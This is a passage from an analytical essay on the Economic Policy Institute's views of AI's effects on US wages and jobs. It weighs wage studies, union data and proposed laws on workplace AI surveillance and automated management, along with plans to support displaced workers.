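Doubts about layoffs attributed to AI don't rule out an effect on hiring. SIEPR reports that personnel executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and positions they avoid filling than in layoffs. A firm can shrink its staff without announcing anything by not replacing people who leave, so the number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI may understate lost job opportunities even if it overstates the layoffs AI caused.

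### What has happened to pay

EPI's theory concerns pay as much as jobs, and AI could hold down wages without putting anyone out of work. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, report in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (July 2026) that this is already happening. They compared occupations in which people had already used Claude for at least half of the tasks with the rest. After 2022, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in the first group, but they detected no effect on employment.

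The finding is weaker than it sounds, partly because only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed. When Edlich and Slok lowered the cutoff from 50% of tasks to 40%, the wage effect shrank to 1.9%. At 60%, it was 1.7% and no longer statistically significant. If AI were holding down pay, the higher cutoff should have produced a bigger effect, because it limits the group to the occupations that used AI most.

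The paper's own list of 11 occupations gives another reason for doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell by 6.1% for computer programmers but rose by 2.6% for customer service representatives, by far the largest of the 11. The simple average for the 11 was a fall of about 0.9%, only about 1.3 percentage points below the 0.4% rise across all 321 occupations. The headline figure compares the years after 2022 with 2015 to 2022, so it may partly reflect slower growth that began before ChatGPT.

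The estimate behind "no detectable effect" on employment is also so imprecise that it is consistent with a fall of about a fifth or a rise of about a tenth.

Other economists have found smaller effects on pay, or none. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis compared 205 occupations for the Dallas Fed and found no overall link between exposure to AI and wage growth since the fall of 2022. But the link varied with the experience premium, which is the extra pay that experienced workers earn over beginners. In occupations with no premium, a standard increase in exposure went with wage growth that was 0.28 percentage points a year lower. In those with a very large premium, such as law, it went with wage growth that was about 0.2 points higher. Davis suggests that AI can replace what people learn from books but adds to the value of what they learn on the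 job.

When firms stop hiring beginners, the average wage can rise even if nobody gets a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore followed people who stayed with the same employer. Among these workers, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, at all ages, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly linked to exposure. The payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Tucker also found slightly slower earnings growth for young workers in exposed industries.

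The largest credible effect on pay is among people who ended up in different jobs. New graduates with the majors most exposed to AI initially earned 13% less, according to the Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption*, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors. Comparing wages within an occupation would miss most of this loss, because a marketing graduate who becomes a waiter doesn't change the average pay of marketing staff. Speakers at EPI's webinar had named this kind of loss as a concern.

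If later research confirms that pay growth in exposed jobs has slowed while employment has held up, the finding could fit EPI's view that employers have more bargaining power than workers. But it would undercut Bivens and Zipperer's reassurance that AI was unlikely to threaten pay directly. Edlich and Slok think firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages, which is close to what EPI would expect of employers with power over pay. Employers already had that power before 2023, however, so if wage growth slowed only in exposed occupations, and only after AI arrived, AI must have reduced either the value of the work or workers' chances of a better offer.

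Competition among workers could also explain the slowdown in pay, even without employer power. If AI does the expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, and their competition for the work lowers pay. None of these studies tests whether pay slowed most where workers had the fewest other employers to choose from, which researchers would need to know to tell the two explanations apart.

The fall in hiring, whatever caused it, may hold down wages later. On Shierholz's account of how pay is set, workers in jobs exposed to AI are in a weaker position to ask for a raise when they see few openings elsewhere.

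### EPI's allies are more worried

Some of the people closest to EPI politically are much more pessimistic. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate labor committee projected that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, well over half the total, within ten years. They got the number by asking ChatGPT to estimate how much of each occupation's workforce the technology could replace, based on government descriptions of the occupations.

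The exposure scores in the payroll study also come from an AI model, GPT-4, which rated the tasks in each occupation. But Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used the ratings only to sort occupations into groups and then checked what had happened to employment in each, whereas Sanders's staff treated the model's answers as a forecast. A chatbot's estimate of what machines could do reveals very little about what firms will pay for, how quickly they will adopt it or what new work people will find. The projection is a warning about what might be possible, and none of the employment data so far suggest losses on anything like that scale.

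Even Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO president and former interim chair of EPI's board, has called AI a leading threat to workers. Still, in April 2026, EPI and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute helped lead a letter from 40 groups telling Congress that workers urgently needed protection from employers' use of AI. The letter focused on discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as economic security, so EPI could sign it without predicting mass unemployment. A union leader also has reasons to warn early, since members need time to bargain over a technology before their employer finishes installing it.

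## What do Shierholz and EPI want governments to do?

EPI would propose most of its policies for AI even if AI did not exist. It wants governments to make unions easier to form, keep unemployment very low, raise labor standards such as the minimum wage, and strengthen social insurance, the public programs that protect people against loss of income. Since September 2024, its staff have added proposals aimed at AI itself, including bans on some kinds of surveillance.

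### How the general program would help

Unions can bargain over pay and how employers use new software. Full employment gives workers without a union some leverage too, and it gives anyone who loses a job to AI a better chance of finding another. In *Federal AI legislation*, written for EPI, Oakford, Bivens and McNicholas (2024) predict that good macroeconomic policy "will dwarf any level of AI penetration" in its importance for wages and employment over the next few decades. That claim is too strong if AI comes to do nearly every job.

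Unemployment benefits give displaced workers time to look for a suitable job. EPI also wants cheaper health care and more secure retirement income, because Americans who get both through an employer take a big risk when they quit. Oakford and colleagues say that nonunion workers' greatest bargaining chip is their ability to leave.

Labor standards work without any bargaining. If AI lets a company give its salaried staff more work, for example, an overtime rule makes the company pay for the extra hours. Shierholz defended such rules to Congress in 2025. They mainly help people with low and middle incomes, so a well-paid programmer would gain little from them.

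In February 2026, EPI published her latest work on the program, *Workers’ resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*, written with McNicholas and Margaret Poydock, also of EPI. Unions represented 16.5 million workers in 2025, 463,000 more than a year earlier and the most in 16 years. They represented 11.2% of all employees but only 6.8% of those in the private sector. On average, workers with a union contract earned 12.8% more than comparable workers without one.

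The three authors also say that more than 50 million workers wanted a union and couldn't get one. This figure is less reliable. In an earlier survey, 43% of nonunion workers said they would vote for a union given the chance, and the authors applied that share to the 130.2 million employees without one, which gives 56 million. But some of those people work in places where most of their colleagues would vote no, and telling a pollster you want a union is easier than campaigning for one against your employer. Still, the share was only 27% in 1977 and 31% in 1994, so demand has clearly grown.

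Shierholz and her co-authors want Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would strengthen private-sector workers' right to organize, and a similar bill for the public sector. They also support the Faster Labor Contracts Act. Employers have to bargain with a new union in good faith, but they don't have to reach an agreement, and most new unions still have no contract after a year. The bill would send stalled negotiations to a mediator and then, if necessary, to an arbitrator whose decision would bind both sides. Faster contracts would matter for AI too, because staff at a newly unionized call center have no agreed limits on monitoring software until they have a contract.

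Another bill would restore the bargaining rights that President Trump took from more than a million federal workers by executive order. The House had passed it in December 2025, but the Senate had not yet done so when the three authors wrote. They want states to extend bargaining rights to farm, domestic and app-based workers, and to repeal "right-to-work" laws, which ban contracts that require everyone a union represents to help pay the union's costs.

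### Why EPI doubted AI-specific laws

In their March 2024 report for the Economic Policy Institute, Bivens and Zipperer wrote that few labor policies aimed specifically at AI would do much to help workers. They gave the example of hiring software in the mid-2010s, when millions of Americans had been out of work for more than six months. Many employers had programmed their software to reject these applicants, and some people proposed banning the practice.

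Bivens and Zipperer thought the real problem was a shortage of jobs, which a ban would not have addressed. If 300 people apply for 100 jobs, 200 won't be hired, whichever applicants the software prefers. Employers would also have found another way to screen out applicants, such as asking for a degree that the job didn't need. Higher aggregate demand could have created more jobs. When overall unemployment did fall later in the decade, long-term unemployment fell even faster.

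This is a good argument about the number of jobs, but a ban might still have done some good by spreading unemployment more evenly, since a year without work can do more damage than a few short spells. The example also has little bearing on safety or privacy rules. A law that stops a warehouse from setting a dangerous pace can protect workers there without causing injuries elsewhere.

Bivens and Zipperer wanted to make employers legally responsible for discrimination by their hiring software and to give regulators enough access to audit it. They also praised the Hollywood writers' contract, which lets writers use AI but stops studios from using it to deny them credit. They objected, however, to national policymakers "trying to micromanage how AI is used in specific workplaces".

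### What EPI wants from AI laws

Oakford, Bivens and McNicholas published their report on September 25, 2024. It reviews the AI bills before Congress in 2023 and 2024, including four that would have placed direct duties on companies.

| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Stop Spying Bosses Act | Employers must disclose what data they collect on workers and why. They may not monitor people off duty or in restrooms, or use surveillance to identify union organizers. |
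| No Robot Bosses Act | Employers may not hire, fire or discipline by software alone. They must test the software for compliance with employment law before using it, and have it independently audited every year. |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Companies must assess automated decision systems for bias and other problems, and report to the Federal Trade Commission. |
| Warehouse Worker Protection Act | Employers must explain work quotas in writing. Quotas may not prevent rest breaks, bathroom visits or compliance with safety rules. |

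Oakford and his co-authors thought these bills addressed real harms. They cited a survey by National Nurses United, a union, in which 30% to 40% of nurses whose employers used AI could not override some of its assessments or predictions. But they argued that the bills would fall short unless workers also gained bargaining power. A warehouse worker who learns how the company calculates a quota still can't do much about it alone. The Economic Policy Institute report therefore proposed a public database of employers' disclosures, which unions and researchers could use, and a right for workers to sue.

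The paper also warned that Congress could be left playing "whack-a-mole", banning one tool while employers moved on to the next. It pointed to the Fair Labor Standards Act, the 1938 law behind the federal minimum wage. Congress considered listing the tricks employers might use to avoid the law, but chose a broad definition of employment that could also cover new ones.

All four bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. According to Robotics & Automation News' *US Congress debates 'no robot bosses' legislation*, a bipartisan group has since reintroduced the No Robot Bosses Act, whose 2023 version never got out of a Senate committee. The new bill would also restrict employers from relying "primarily" on software.

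EPI keeps the general program and adds several bans in *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, its undated joint recommendations with the Center for American Progress, the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center and the National Employment Law Project. The four groups would prohibit facial and emotion recognition at work, tracking of union activity, software that predicts workers' behavior, and the collection of health information unrelated to the job. Employers would have to disclose their monitoring and automated decisions in a form that workers could use.

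The groups would also ban using AI to fire or discipline anyone without human involvement. A manager could get around that by approving whatever the software recommends, and Oakford and colleagues had noted that companies already tend to claim that technology doesn't make these decisions alone. The next demand is more useful because it applies whenever AI played a part in such a decision. Human supervisors would have to run a fair process, with adequate warning before a dismissal and a chance to correct faulty data.

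The recommendations on discrimination rely mostly on existing law, with more money for the agencies that enforce it and new guidance and standards on AI. A later administration could withdraw the guidance without asking Congress. The groups also want limits on automated staffing decisions that could endanger workers, clients or the public. They want clarification that workers have the right to bargain over AI, and they ask Congress to consider sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry.

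The letter that EPI helped lead in April 2026 is less detailed. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the signers ask for a federal law that protects workers' rights and livelihoods and leaves states free to go further. They object to Trump's attempt to block state AI laws through an executive order in December 2025. They also complain that the Senate has yet to consider comprehensive AI legislation, nearly two years after a bipartisan group of senators published a plan for it. At its webinar in May, EPI said its biggest concern about state action was federal limits on state laws.

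### Has EPI changed its mind?

EPI still puts its general program first, but the bans are a real change. A federal ban on emotion recognition at work would restrict how employers use a particular tool, which is close to what Bivens and Zipperer had warned against. The tone has also changed. In 2024 they called debates about AI "faddish", while the 2026 letter told Congress that workers "cannot afford to wait".

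Some of the difference comes from the coalitions, since an organization that writes with others has to accept some of their priorities. The subject also differs, because Bivens and Zipperer were writing mainly about jobs and wages, while most of the new rules concern how employers treat their workers. Believing that AI won't cause mass unemployment is consistent with believing that employers shouldn't use it to scan workers' faces.

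But treatment and pay are hard to separate, as Bivens and Zipperer's own account of monitoring suggests. One idea from the webinar also fits poorly with their argument. According to EPI, when its speakers were asked how to put a check on AI companies, they suggested a "token tax", which would make AI more expensive to use and so slow its spread. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process.) If new technology is mostly good for workers, as EPI maintains, there is little reason to slow it down. The tax does not appear in the joint recommendations.

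### Do union contracts give workers a say?

The best evidence on whether giving workers a say makes a difference comes from *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), published by Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank that studies inequality. Its author, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, is a political scientist at Columbia University who served in the Biden administration. He worked with the polling firm YouGov in early 2025 to survey 1,634 union members about whether their contracts had any terms on electronic monitoring or automated tools for tracking workers.

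About 38% said yes, 42% didn't know, and the rest said no. The most common term, which 23% reported, required employers to tell workers before introducing such tools. Only 12% said they had the right to correct the data. According to Equitable Growth, 54.5% of members of the service employees' union reported at least one term, compared with only 17.4% of members of AFSCME, a large public-sector union.

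Members with these terms were more likely to say that they understood the technology and had a meaningful say in how their employer used it. Hertel-Fernandez notes that this doesn't prove the terms made the difference, since a strong union might win good contract language and also get its way informally. Limits on data collection and the right to dispute decisions, which sound like the toughest terms, had no clear link to members' sense of influence. Across the whole sample, 38% felt they had meaningful input and 34% felt they didn't.

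These terms are also hard to attribute to recent bargaining over AI, since 51% of members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier reported at least one, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. In an earlier survey, Hertel-Fernandez found that union members were 33% more likely than other workers to report regular automated monitoring. Union members may know more about monitoring because their contracts require employers to tell them, but the result does not support the idea that unions keep monitoring out.

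The survey measures what members believe about their contracts and has no data on pay, injuries or job losses. It supports EPI's claim that unions can win workers some say over technology, but doesn't test the larger claim that they can win workers a share of the gains.

Studies and reporting on particular industries provide a little evidence of what unions can do. Oakford and colleagues cite research on call centers by Sean O'Brady and Virginia Doellgast, who found that where unions were more involved, employers used monitoring more for training and workers were less emotionally exhausted. In journalism, the president of the NewsGuild told Axios that the union had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI terms (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, 2026). The guild's members at Politico used their contract to force management into arbitration.

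### Too few unions, one employer at a time

But most Americans have no union to do any of this. Hertel-Fernandez found that union members in the most heavily monitored industries, such as retail and warehousing, were not the most likely to report contract terms about monitoring. He concluded that the country needs direct regulation as well as bargaining.

Marty Manley, a former leader in the Machinists Union and assistant secretary of labor, takes the objection further in an essay for American Compass, a conservative think tank friendly to organized labor. He writes that traditional unions "cannot help much" with AI. They represent few private-sector workers, and US labor law at best lets them bargain with one company at a time. A new tool usually affects a whole industry, so a company that accepts limits on it may lose business to rivals that don't. Manley expects unionized companies to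 resist such limits, and thinks many unions then become hostile to technology in general.

EPI would reply that unions are scarce because the law makes them hard to form, and that the law can change. It also relies on full employment and social insurance, which help people without a union contract. It largely agrees with Manley about bargaining with one employer at a time. Oakford and colleagues suggest boards of employers, workers and members of the public that would negotiate standards for an entire industry, and Manley wants wage boards that would do much the same. He also recommends elected works councils to discuss new technology inside each company, and seats for workers on corporate boards, though he says the research suggests that board seats do not raise pay.

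EPI's replies are reasonable, but they depend on Congress passing laws that it has not acted on for years. Without them, progress would be very slow. The private-sector unionization rate rose by 0.1 percentage points in 2025, which Shierholz and her co-authors rightly treat as good news after years of decline, but at that pace it would take 32 years to reach 10%. If AI changes work quickly, most of the workers it affects will not have a union.

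### Preparing for job losses directly

Equitable Growth has focused more on people who lose their jobs. In its November 2026 plan, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, it accepts that nobody knows how fast AI will displace workers or how many it will affect. EPI treats that uncertainty as a reason to stay focused on older problems, while Equitable Growth calls it "no excuse" for failing to pass policies that could help workers today.

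The plan follows a year of work on what such help would require. In March, Equitable Growth (2026) found that Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, had failed to reach many of them. It concluded that help with AI-related job losses would have to match the scale of the problem, arrive quickly and let workers choose their own next step. In July, Equitable Growth asked in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* whether a system that replaces only part of a worker's wages for a limited time could cope with millions of displaced people. By September, it was urging policymakers to strengthen social insurance before any disruption.

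EPI and Equitable Growth agree on much of this. EPI also wants better unemployment insurance and training, and it values generous benefits partly because they strengthen the bargaining position of people who still have jobs. But its AI proposals cover unemployment insurance in only a few lines and don't specify how large the payments should be or how quickly they should arrive. Equitable Growth is right to worry about those details, because the trade program existed for decades and many of the workers who needed it got nothing.

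Unemployment insurance and union contracts don't do enough for young people who can't find a first job in the occupations most exposed to AI. A new graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, and a union contract can't protect someone the employer never hired. Of EPI's proposals, full employment would probably help these graduates most, because employers who are short of staff have more reason to hire and train beginners.
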